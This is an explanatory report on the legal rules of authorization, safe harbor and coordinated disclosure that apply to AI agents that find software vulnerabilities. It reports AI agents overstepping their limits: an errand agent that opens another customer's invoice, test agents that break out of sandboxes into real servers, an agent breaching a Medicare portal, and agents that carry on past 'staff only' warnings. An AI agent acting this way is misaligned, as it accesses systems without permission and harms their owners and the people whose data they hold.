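# Safe harbor and rules of engagement for AI agents that find vulnerabilities

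## How software flaws are found, reported and fixed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that lets a person do something the owner did not intend to allow, such as read another customer's records or take control of the machine. Using a vulnerability is called exploiting it, and code that does so is called an exploit. For decades, the researchers who looked for vulnerabilities in other people's software were human, and the laws and customs about who may test what, whom to tell and how long to keep quiet developed with humans in mind.

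AI agents now do a good deal of the searching for software flaws. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. Some agents look for flaws because their operator, the person or organization that set them running, told them to. Others find a flaw while doing an unrelated task. In both cases, somebody has to work out whether the agent had permission for what it did and who should be told what it found. The rules for deciding this are older than AI agents, and they are easiest to understand by following one flaw from discovery to fix.

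### From discovery to publication

Satchel is a hypothetical open-source library, meaning that anyone may read and copy its code. It unpacks compressed archives. One unpaid volunteer, the maintainer, looks after it, and several thousand web applications use it to open the files their users upload. Satchel saves each file in an archive to the application's uploads folder under the name given in the archive, without checking whether that name contains the two dots that mean "go up one folder". An attacker can therefore name a file so that Satchel saves it outside the uploads folder and overwrites the application's settings.

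A researcher reading the code notices the missing check. She is now the finder, but she only suspects a flaw. To test her suspicion, she installs Satchel on her own computer, builds an archive that should place an empty file one folder too high, and sees the file appear there. She now has a proof of concept. If she had sent the same archive to a hospital's upload page to see whether it worked there too, she would have accessed someone else's computer. Under most anti-hacking laws, whether that is legal depends on whether the owner gave permission.

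She writes to the maintainer in private, giving the affected version, the steps to repeat, what an attacker could gain and possibly a suggested fix. Telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or CVD. The maintainer repeats her steps and decides whether she is right, which security teams call triage. Many reports are closed at this stage because the behavior is intentional, someone else has already reported it, or the flaw is real but in code that no attacker can reach. The maintainer confirms Satchel's flaw, rates it as high severity, writes a patch that rejects any name with two dots in it, and asks the finder to try to get around the patch. Both of them keep the flaw secret in the meantime. This period is called the embargo, and finders usually set a deadline for it so that the maintainer cannot leave a report unaddressed indefinitely.

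Before releasing the fix, the maintainer requests a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each known flaw one identifier so that different organizations can be sure they mean the same bug. The maintainer then releases the new version with an advisory, a short notice that describes the flaw, names the affected versions and normally credits the finder. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists a real flaw of the same type as Satchel's on its public disclosure dashboard. CVE-2026-40383 is a high-severity flaw in the website software Joomla, found with Claude. A manipulated path could make a site load a program file that it should not load.

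After the fixed version of Satchel is published, applications that use the old version remain at risk until their owners update, and anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

### With and without an invitation

Satchel's finder could work on a copy, but many flaws exist only in a running system, such as a company's website or a bank's payment service. To find those flaws, an outsider has to test the running system itself. Outsiders do this in three settings.

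In a penetration test, the owner of a system hires people to attack it for a fixed period and report what they find. The contract protects the testers by putting the owner's permission in writing. A companion document, the rules of engagement, states what the testers may touch, how and when they may do so, and when they must stop. The scope is the list of systems and methods that the permission covers, and a tester who goes outside it loses the contract's protection.

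Other owners have a standing invitation for anyone to test their systems. A vulnerability disclosure policy, or VDP, is an organization's public statement of how to report flaws to it and what testing it allows. A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. The tester's protection is a safe harbor, a promise that the organization will not take legal action over research that meets its stated conditions. *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, from the nonprofit disclose.io, which publishes model wording for such promises, describes safe harbor as covering people who act in good faith "as the recipient defines it", so the organization that receives the report also decides what counts as good faith.

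Some researchers look for flaws without being asked. A customer might notice something odd on an airline's booking site and investigate it, with no contract or published promise to rely on. Since 2022, US federal prosecutors have had instructions not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the country's main anti-hacking law, but the airline can still sue. Legal threats against researchers are common enough that a nonprofit, the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, helps them pay for lawyers.

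### What agents add

Automated tools have long searched for flaws. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes, without analyzing what the code is for. A language model works from the text of the code, much as Satchel's finder did, and can reason about which input would cause a failure. For example, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, software that many programs use to encode and decode video. The vulnerability was in a line of code that automated tools had hit five million times without catching the problem. The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

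Language models have quickly become better at finding vulnerabilities. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark of vulnerability finding, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, during a collaboration with its maker, Mozilla. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

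An agent also does not get tired or bored, and its operator can run as many copies as the budget allows. Project Glasswing is the largest effort of this kind with published totals. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, giving Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The project uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's scanning of open-source software added another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these flaws have been rated critical or high so far. Anthropic based the larger total on a survey of only some of its partners, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

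Much smaller numbers are also cited for the same project, because people count reports at different stages. Anthropic's dashboard covers only the open-source work and shows how the number of findings falls between the first suspicion and the fix. The figures below are Anthropic's counts as of November 2, 2026, and the definitions draw on its *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
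|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw from the models, before any check |
| Outside review | 6,376 | Candidates that security firms working with Anthropic have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings the firms judged real, including duplicates and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Sent to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 directly from Anthropic, across 680 projects |
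| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that drew a reply |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which the project has released a fix |
| Identifiers | 733 | 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub; one flaw can have both |

The widest gaps come before the outside review and before the patch, the two steps where a person has to work on each finding.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year, and reports that only two are known to have been exploited by attackers. VulnCheck, a security vendor, also cites just 217 fixes, but that figure covers only entries marked as fixed in the dashboard's public ledger. The dashboard itself counts 629 patched flaws. These figures don't contradict the 129,000. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders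 can measure only the open-source part. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the flaw never appears in the ledger.

OpenAI runs a comparable program with a narrower target. In November 2026, *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run against the kernel of Linux, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The run validated 948 flaws of one type, local privilege escalation, which lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. OpenAI split the work into stages. Scout and analyst agents looked for flaws, and later stages validated each flaw, assessed whether an attacker could exploit it, and drafted a patch. The run cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research* that this came to roughly $1,280 per flaw, each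 with a working exploit. Requiring a working exploit is a stricter test than most bug reports face, so the 948 and the 129,000 are not directly comparable.

American companies are not the only ones whose models can find vulnerabilities. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. It also reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Separate searches can find the same bug. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security firm Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and how another firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently.

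### Sent to look, or stumbling on it

All of these agents were instructed to search. Searching at scale is one of the two situations in which an agent finds a flaw, and it fits the older settings fairly well, at least on permission. A Glasswing partner that scans its own product is both operator and owner. Anthropic's scans of open-source projects began without an invitation, on code that anyone may copy. For closed-source software, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers only research that the company has obtained authorization to do. Since October 2026, open-source projects have also been able to invite regular free scans by signing up for a service called OSS Scanner. An operator who plans a search picks the targets in advance, and so has time to ask permission and arrange where the reports will go. The greater difficulty is the volume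 of reports and the hours that maintainers must spend checking them.

An agent can also find a vulnerability by chance. Suppose an operator tells an agent to collect last year's invoices from a supplier's website. When one download fails, the agent sees that the web address ends in a number, tries the next number up, and receives another customer's invoice. It has found a vulnerability and exploited it in the same step. Nobody chose the supplier's site as a target or set a scope for testing it, and the operator may never learn what happened unless the agent mentions it. A human bookkeeper could do the same thing by accident, but would probably stop on seeing a stranger's name and would know whom in the office to tell. Whether an agent would stop, or know whom to tell, depends on its training and instructions.

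### AI as finder and AI as target

In writing on AI policy, "AI safe harbor" usually means protection for people who test AI systems. For example, a developer might promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for trying to make its chatbot misbehave. This report uses the term for protection that covers AI agents searching for vulnerabilities.

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) introduced a bounty for people who find flaws in Google's AI products. Google had already paid more than $430,000 for such reports under earlier programs. In the same post, Google presented CodeMender, an agent that repairs vulnerable code, and pointed to Big Sleep, an AI-based effort that had already discovered unknown flaws in widely used software.

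In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a common form for reporting flaws in AI systems. They define a flaw to include any conditions or behaviors that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could qualify, even if nobody has broken into anything. A vulnerability in the sense that matters for hacking law is narrower, because it must let someone do what the system's owner did not intend to allow. The categories overlap when an agent finds a security hole in an AI company's own website or model server. The company is then an owner like any other, and the agent's operator needs its permission just as a human tester would.

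## Who can consent to a test, and to what

Satchel's finder would have needed the hospital's permission to try her archive on its upload page. Anti-hacking laws call that permission authorization. In the United States, the CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information by doing so. Congress passed the act in 1986 without an exception for security testing. Under its literal text, a tester who breaks into a server to help its owner commits the same offense as a thief, unless the owner agreed to the test.

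### The words of the statute

The act covers two kinds of conduct. The first is accessing a computer "without authorization", which Congress never defined. It fits an outsider with no right to be on the machine. The second is exceeding authorized access, which applies to people who have some right to be there, such as an employee with a login or a customer with an account. Congress defined this as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Both prohibitions apply to nearly every device on the internet, because the act protects any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication.

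An owner can also sue under the act after losing at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. A company that pays consultants for a few days to work out what an agent did on its server could reach that amount even if the agent damaged nothing.

Courts disagreed for years about what "exceeds authorized access" means in the CFAA, until the Supreme Court ruled on the phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own valid login to look up a license plate in a police database for money, although his department allowed such searches only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the act. A person exceeds authorized access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, and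 people do not break the act by accessing permitted information for an improper purpose, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes the rule.

The ruling helps finders who stay within their permission but leaves those who exceed it exposed, even if they mean well. Suppose an operator gives an agent the login to his own account with a supplier and tells it to look for flaws. While the agent opens only the operator's invoices, he is within his permission, whatever he hopes to find. But if motive is irrelevant, a good motive does not protect him once the agent opens another customer's invoice. His wish to warn the supplier may matter to a prosecutor under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, but it does not give him permission to read that invoice.

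The Court described access as a gate that is either open or closed, but expressly declined to decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, counts as a gate or whether a contract or company policy can also be one. The answer matters a great deal for a site that prohibits automated testing in its terms of use but does nothing to block it.

The stranger's invoice is hard for the same reason. The supplier never meant to show it to other customers, but its site sends it to anyone who changes a number in the web address. US prosecutors brought a case on similar facts after Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler used a script in 2010 to run through identification numbers on an AT&T website and collect about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the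 wrong state, so it never ruled on whether he had lacked authorization.

### From a signed contract to a refusal

An owner can make its wishes known with a contract, with a public offer, by saying nothing, or by refusing.

A signed contract is the clearest form of consent. It names the parties, the systems and the dates, and the owner cannot easily claim later that it did not know about the test. The usual weakness is that the person who signed may not have had the authority to agree.

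A vulnerability disclosure policy or bug bounty is a standing offer to the public. A tester accepts it by keeping to its conditions, without signing anything, and has permission only within those conditions. For example, an airline might invite tests of its booking site but exclude the payment page. An agent that starts on the booking site has permission, but its operator loses it if the agent follows the checkout link and begins testing the payment page. Whether the owner has also promised not to sue depends on the safe harbor wording.

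Many owners publish no policy, but a company that puts up a public web page still consents to some access, because it expects strangers to read the page. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, went further in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ, a data analytics company, was automatically copying public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn had told it to stop. Ropes & Gray cite the case for the rule that scraping publicly available data is not access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had broken the site's user agreement, so a finder who is safe from the CFAA can still lose a contract case.

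An owner's silence does not plausibly permit guessing passwords or sending a site input designed to make its database reveal its contents. A finder who relies on silence can therefore often notice a flaw but not confirm it. For example, an agent may see in a public page's code that the site runs an old version of Satchel, but the owner's silence could not be taken to permit sending the site a malicious archive to find out whether the flaw works there.

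Some owners do not consent to any testing. Services Australia is the government agency responsible for the online systems of Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits, and Medicare, the public health insurance scheme (an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026). Its *Report a cyber security system risk* asks anyone who identifies a potential flaw to report it as soon as possible, but tells them "not [to] test or try to access our systems" to look for one. The agency promises to acknowledge each report within five business days. It does not pay finders, but offers to credit them by name on a list that has five people on it.

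The agency wants reports to include the steps to reproduce the flaw and any code or test accounts the finder created. Its examples of reportable flaws include SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. A finder can seldom confirm such a flaw, or write steps to reproduce it, without trying it. The policy therefore works best for people who come across a problem in ordinary use, and anyone who sends a complete report risks documenting a breach of the policy.

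An agent's operator may also never see a refusal like this one, because it is on a help page that the agent has no reason to open during an unrelated task. Australian criminal law would apply to a breach of the agency's systems. Under the CFAA, a refusal is clearest when the owner told the particular visitor to stay out.

### Consent from the wrong party

In September 2019, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn broke into the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa at night. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire Labs, to test its defenses. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the job covered five buildings, and the client had specifically asked for covert entry after hours. At the Judicial Branch's own building, a state trooper ran into them, checked their authorization and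 let them carry on.

The two men found an unlocked door at the Dallas County Courthouse, closed it, got past it again to document the weakness, and set off the alarm. They waited for someone to come. Six officers arrived, confirmed the job was genuine, and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them jailed. They faced felony charges carrying up to seven years in prison.

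Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) lists the charges as third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. They were dropped at the end of January 2020, but the testers' own lawsuit took another six years to settle. *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) reports that on January 21, 2026, the defendants agreed to pay $600,000. Martin Diaz was the testers' lawyer, so his account, like their own statement, gives only one side. He calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state's judicial branch, and complains that the judicial branch distanced itself from the men after the arrest.

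The dispute arose because Iowa's counties provide the buildings that house the state's courts. The state had a good claim to decide how to test its courts' security, as did the county to decide who could break into its courthouse at night. The charges were dropped and the lawsuit was settled, so neither case produced a ruling on whether the state's permission was enough. Even a genuine contract with a genuine client may not prevent a tester's arrest if someone else controls the premises.

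Control of a computer system is divided in the same way, though usually less visibly. Suppose a clinic hires a firm to test its booking website with an AI agent. The clinic wrote the booking software itself, but it runs the software on servers rented from a cloud company and sends patients to a payment processor to pay. The clinic can consent to a test of its own software and settings, but not to a test of the payment processor's systems, which also serve thousands of other businesses.

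The clinic can consent to tests on its rented servers because the host lets its customers do so, within limits. Large cloud companies publish testing rules for their customers. Amazon Web Services, for instance, lets customers test what they run on many of its services without asking first, but it restricts some methods, such as flooding a system with traffic. If the host had no such rules, the testing firm would want the host's agreement as well.

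All of this looks like one website to a patient, and it may to an agent too, since a single click leads from the clinic's page to the processor's. The contract therefore has to identify who controls each part, and someone has to get consent from each of them before the test.

### Permission from the agent's user

Many agents act for an operator who already has an account on the system and can let the agent use that account. The Ninth Circuit has twice considered whether that permission is enough when the site's owner has refused the agent, and reached different results.

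The earlier case was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it got its users' permission to send their Facebook friends messages promoting the service. Facebook sent a letter demanding that Power Ventures stop, and blocked its IP address. Power Ventures switched addresses and kept going.

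The court held that the users' permission was arguably enough at first, but not after Facebook sent its letter. The judges compared this to borrowing jewelry from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend can hand over the key, but if the bank has thrown the borrower out for turning up with a shotgun, the borrower needs the bank's permission as well as the friend's. The judges also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not, by itself, violate the CFAA. Facebook won its CFAA claim because it had directly refused Power Ventures permission.

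Amazon relied on the same reasoning when it sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had tried to block the assistant and sent a letter demanding that Perplexity keep it out of the store. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" of a violation after Amazon's letter. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold during the appeal.

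At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps the user was "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, as the investor site Stockopedia reported. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which matters because the CFAA punishes only intentional access.

The court ruled for Perplexity on August 4, 2026, by asking who had entered Amazon's computers in the first place. WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, sets out the steps:

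1. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next on the page.
4. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's.

Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive if they directed the assistant through password-protected pages. The judges answered that giving instructions is not the same as gaining entry. The assistant had not gained entry either, because the CFAA applies to persons and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person". That left the user as the one who gained entry. The judges added that courts should resolve doubts about the CFAA's meaning against liability because it is a criminal statute. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary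 customers who use an agent to shop.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to the legal site FindLaw. The court refused on September 10 and left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

None of this established that a user's permission overrides an owner's refusal. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court never reached the question of authorization, because its answer on access decided the appeal. *Power Ventures* is still good law. The decision did change who has to answer for the agent's visit. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate its users'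 access through its terms of service.

On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a pop-up telling customers that an unauthorized agent violates the conditions of use they agreed to. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) observes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. The accusation could still affect the hacking claim, because the judges based their August ruling on their understanding of how Comet worked at an early stage of the case and limited it to the record before them.

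When an agent looks for vulnerabilities, who counts as accessing the target's computers depends on how the developer built the agent and who started it. If a customer runs an agent in a browser on his own laptop and tells it to probe a shop's website, then under the court's reasoning he is the one accessing the shop's computers, and the agent's developer is probably not liable under the CFAA. Many agents instead run in the developer's data center and connect directly to the target. WSGR warns companies to avoid such direct connections because the decision depended on their absence. When an AI company uses its own agent to look for flaws, no customer is involved, so the company is the operator and cannot attribute the access to anyone else.

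A user's permission is also less useful to an agent that looks for vulnerabilities than to one that shops. A shopping agent needs only what the user's own account can reach. A vulnerability like the one in the invoice example involves other people's records, which the user was never authorized to access.

### One's own copy

All of these disputes arose because someone entered premises or a computer that another party controlled. A finder who downloads a program and attacks it on her own machine controls that machine, so she needs no one else's authorization. Under the CFAA, it makes no difference whether she studies the code for an hour or has a thousand agents study it for a month.

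Much of the large-scale searching that AI companies do is of this kind. Anthropic's scans of open-source projects and OpenAI's run against the Linux kernel both examined code that anyone may copy. A company can find 948 ways to take over a Linux machine without touching anyone else's. The law of access barely applies to such work, however dangerous the results would be if misused.

Other laws can still apply to a private copy. Commercial software licenses often prohibit reverse engineering, and US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, with an exemption for good-faith security research. Open-source licenses generally allow people to study and modify the code, which is one reason open-source software is the easiest to search for vulnerabilities.

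Testing a copy also reveals less than testing a live system. Satchel's finder can prove that the library is flawed, but she can't learn from her copy which of the several thousand applications using it are exposed. Some will have added their own check on file names, and others will run Satchel in a part of the system where an overwritten file does no harm. Flaws in how a company has set up its own servers don't appear in any copy either. Finding those requires testing the live system, which again requires consent.

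An agent can also move from a copy to a live system in the middle of a job. Programmers sometimes leave a working password in published code by mistake. Reading that password in a downloaded copy is not access to anyone's computer. But an agent told to report only confirmed flaws might well test the password on the company's server, and its operator would then be entering someone else's machine. The fact that the password is public does not give the operator permission to use it.

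### Cyberattacks in state AI law

Even a finder who works only on her own copy needs an AI developer to let its model help. US state legislatures have started to require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic misuse, including cyberattacks. disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) compares how ten bills, four of them already law, describe that risk. Most of the descriptions don't mention whether the system's owner had consented.

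| Measure | What the developer must plan for | Harm required | Is permission part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506 (not enacted) | A cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | Over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Laws in California, Illinois (SB 315) and New York | A model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
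| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | The same, with "cyberattack" defined | The same | Yes |

Connecticut's 2026 law, as disclose.io quotes it, counts access as a cyberattack only if it took place "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and corrupted data or a system or made them unavailable. A penetration test that stays within its contract is therefore not a cyberattack in Connecticut, even if an unsupervised agent runs it and knocks a server offline. Michigan's wording has no such limit, so its phrase "assisted by" could cover a consultant's use of a model to help sort the results of a scan that her client ordered. California's wording excludes work that a person directs, but an agent running an approved test overnight may have no meaningful human oversight at the time.

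These laws apply to developers and do not make finders liable, and no ordinary test comes near the level of harm they require. disclose.io worries about an indirect effect, which it labels an inference. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to make its model refuse ambiguous security requests, and if the legal definition ignores permission, the developer has no reason to ask about permission first. Developers were already refusing such requests before any of these bills existed, so it is hard to tell how much difference the laws make.

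Connecticut's wording is the best of the group, but it leaves gaps. A thief and a hired tester can send a model the same request, so the developer cannot tell from the request which of them has a contract. A developer that asked for the contract would still have to judge whether the client had the power to sign it. In Iowa, six officers and a sheriff could not agree on that question even with the testers present. The definition also covers only access that impairs data or systems, so an agent that copied a million patient records without changing anything would apparently fall outside it.

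## Good faith under the 2022 US charging policy

In the United States, a good motive can determine whether federal prosecutors charge a finder who enters someone else's computer without permission, although it does not make the entry authorized. On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department directed its lawyers for the first time not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, this turned a longstanding informal position into official policy. The policy matters only to people who lacked authorization, because a tester who keeps to her contract has committed no offense.

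The policy is written for a defendant who had some purpose in entering the computer. When an agent gets in by itself, its operator may have had no purpose there and may not have known the computer existed.

### The definition and its origin

In the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the section of its manual for prosecutors that deals with the CFAA, the department tells them to decline a case if the defendant's conduct was good-faith security research and the defendant intended it to be. The definition has three conditions:

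1. The person accesses the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in good faith.
2. She works "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
3. She uses what she learns "primarily" to make that kind of device, machine or online service safer, or to protect the people who use it.

The department took this definition from a copyright exemption for security researchers, which the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, recommended in October 2021. The Register recommends exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks every three years. This one covers devices that researchers lawfully acquired or have the owner's permission to test, so copyright officials did not have to decide how a well-meaning stranger should behave on someone else's server. The Justice Department borrowed the definition but not the permission requirement,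 which would have made a policy on unauthorized access pointless. Prosecutors therefore have no guidance on how many records an uninvited finder may open to confirm a flaw, or how soon the finder must report it.

The manual's one example of bad faith is looking for security holes to extort the owners. A finder who tells a company that she will publish in three months is setting a deadline, but threatening to publish unless the company pays her is extortion. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) describes people who prove a flaw in a cryptocurrency service by transferring the coins to themselves, then demand a bounty before they return them. It leaves open whether prosecutors would accept that as research. An operator who tells an agent to find flaws and get paid for them could end up in the same position if the agent writes the demand itself.

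### What prosecutors have to prove

Good faith is only one of eight factors in deciding whether a prosecution would serve the department's goals. The policy also sets conditions that can stop a case before prosecutors consider motive. They may charge access "without authorization" only if nobody with the power to grant access had authorized the defendant under any circumstances. They may charge a defendant with exceeding authorized access only if the computer's code or configuration divides it into areas, and the defendant was entitled to use some areas and completely barred from others. In both kinds of case, the defendant must have known the facts that made the access unauthorized.

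Breaking a public website's terms of use is not enough for a charge, but ignoring a letter to stay out can be, if the defendant received and understood it. A narrow exception also covers contracts and policies that ban someone from particular files in all circumstances. For example, an employee could in theory face charges for opening an unlocked payroll folder that the company forbids its staff to open. Crowell & Moring doubts that this exception fits the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Van Buren*.

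The agent that opened a stranger's invoice by changing a number in a web address is a difficult case under these rules. The manual gives a customer of a web service who opens someone else's account as an example of a chargeable offense. The supplier's site gave each customer a separate account but never checked the account before sending an invoice, so a defense lawyer could argue that its code did not restrict access to the invoices. Prosecutors could answer that the policy does not require the protection to work. They probably have the better argument on that point, though the defense probably has the better one on knowledge.

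The manual suggests three ways to prove knowledge: technology meant to limit access, messages telling the defendant to keep out, and the defendant's own statements or behavior. When an agent encounters the first two, no person may see them. An agent can read a notice that a page is for staff only and carry on while its operator is asleep. Its log shows that it processed the warning, but the policy's test is what the defendant knew at the time of the access, and the operator had not yet read the log. An operator who received an alert and let the agent continue would be in a much worse position.

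Before charging anyone under the CFAA, a prosecutor must also consult the department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS). To go ahead against the section's written recommendation, the prosecutor must first inform the Deputy Attorney General's office, and must get its approval if the charge is exceeding authorized access. The first federal case about an agent's unplanned break-in should therefore go through specialists in Washington before anyone is charged.

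### Whether the policy still stands

In May 2026, the manual still contained the text dated May 2022. The Department of Justice has archived its announcement of the policy under a general warning that the information may be outdated. That warning does not repeal the policy, which is in the manual.

The White House has, however, changed the department's priorities. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish report in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. A prosecutor can follow that order and still decline cases of good-faith research, but it could make a difference in close cases. Another of the manual's eight factors is the need for deterrence, which is greater when a crime belongs to a new and growing area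 or involves a novel technique, and prosecutors could easily argue that both are true of a case involving an AI agent.

### Search, errand and test

Three agents show how much the definition depends on what the operator wanted.

- **The search agent.** A consultant sends an agent to look for flaws in an airline's booking site without asking the airline.
- **The errand agent.** An operator asks for last year's invoices, and the agent opens a stranger's invoice on the supplier's site.
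- **The test agent.** An AI developer scores a model on how many practice machines it can break into. Because of a mistake in the network settings, the agent breaks into a real company's server. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported accidents during such tests in July 2026.

The consultant meets the "solely" condition if she only wanted to find and report flaws. She would have trouble meeting it if she also wanted the airline's unpublished fares for another client. An AI company would have the same trouble if it sent agents to other people's live websites both to find flaws and to collect training data.

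The errand operator's agent entered for bookkeeping reasons, and that doesn't change even if the agent describes the flaw and he reports it to the supplier that afternoon. Suppose he sees the stranger's invoice and tells the agent to try one more number, to confirm the problem before he writes to the supplier. That second access has a testing purpose, so it fits the definition better than the accidental one, even though it was deliberate. But he also loses his other defense, because he now knows that the invoices belong to other people.

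The test agent's developer wanted to measure its hacking ability. AI developers reasonably regard such tests as security work, but the definition is about investigating a flaw, and the developer had no interest in the flaws of the company whose server the agent entered. The test agent's access therefore also fits poorly with the requirement that access be "solely" for that purpose.

The second condition concerns how the person planned the work, so an accident does not automatically rule out good faith. A prosecutor could look at how the consultant configured the agent. A cap on requests, a block on deleting data and an automatic stop at the first personal record would all support her claim of good faith. A line in the instructions asking the agent to be careful would help less, since agents sometimes ignore their instructions.

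The main precaution for the test agent is the sealed environment. Cohen and colleagues report that OpenAI's sandbox had one link to outside software and that the test ran with reduced safeguards. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, notes that Anthropic's tests also lacked the filters and monitoring used on its public models. Developers have a good reason to remove such safeguards when they want to know what a model can do, but the sandbox is then the only protection for everyone outside it.

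"Primarily" is looser than "solely", so the consultant may use her discovery to advertise her business, provided she mainly uses it to get the flaw fixed. The errand operator easily meets this condition by reporting the flaw. The test developer learns something about its own model, but the company whose server the agent entered benefits only if the developer tells it what happened.

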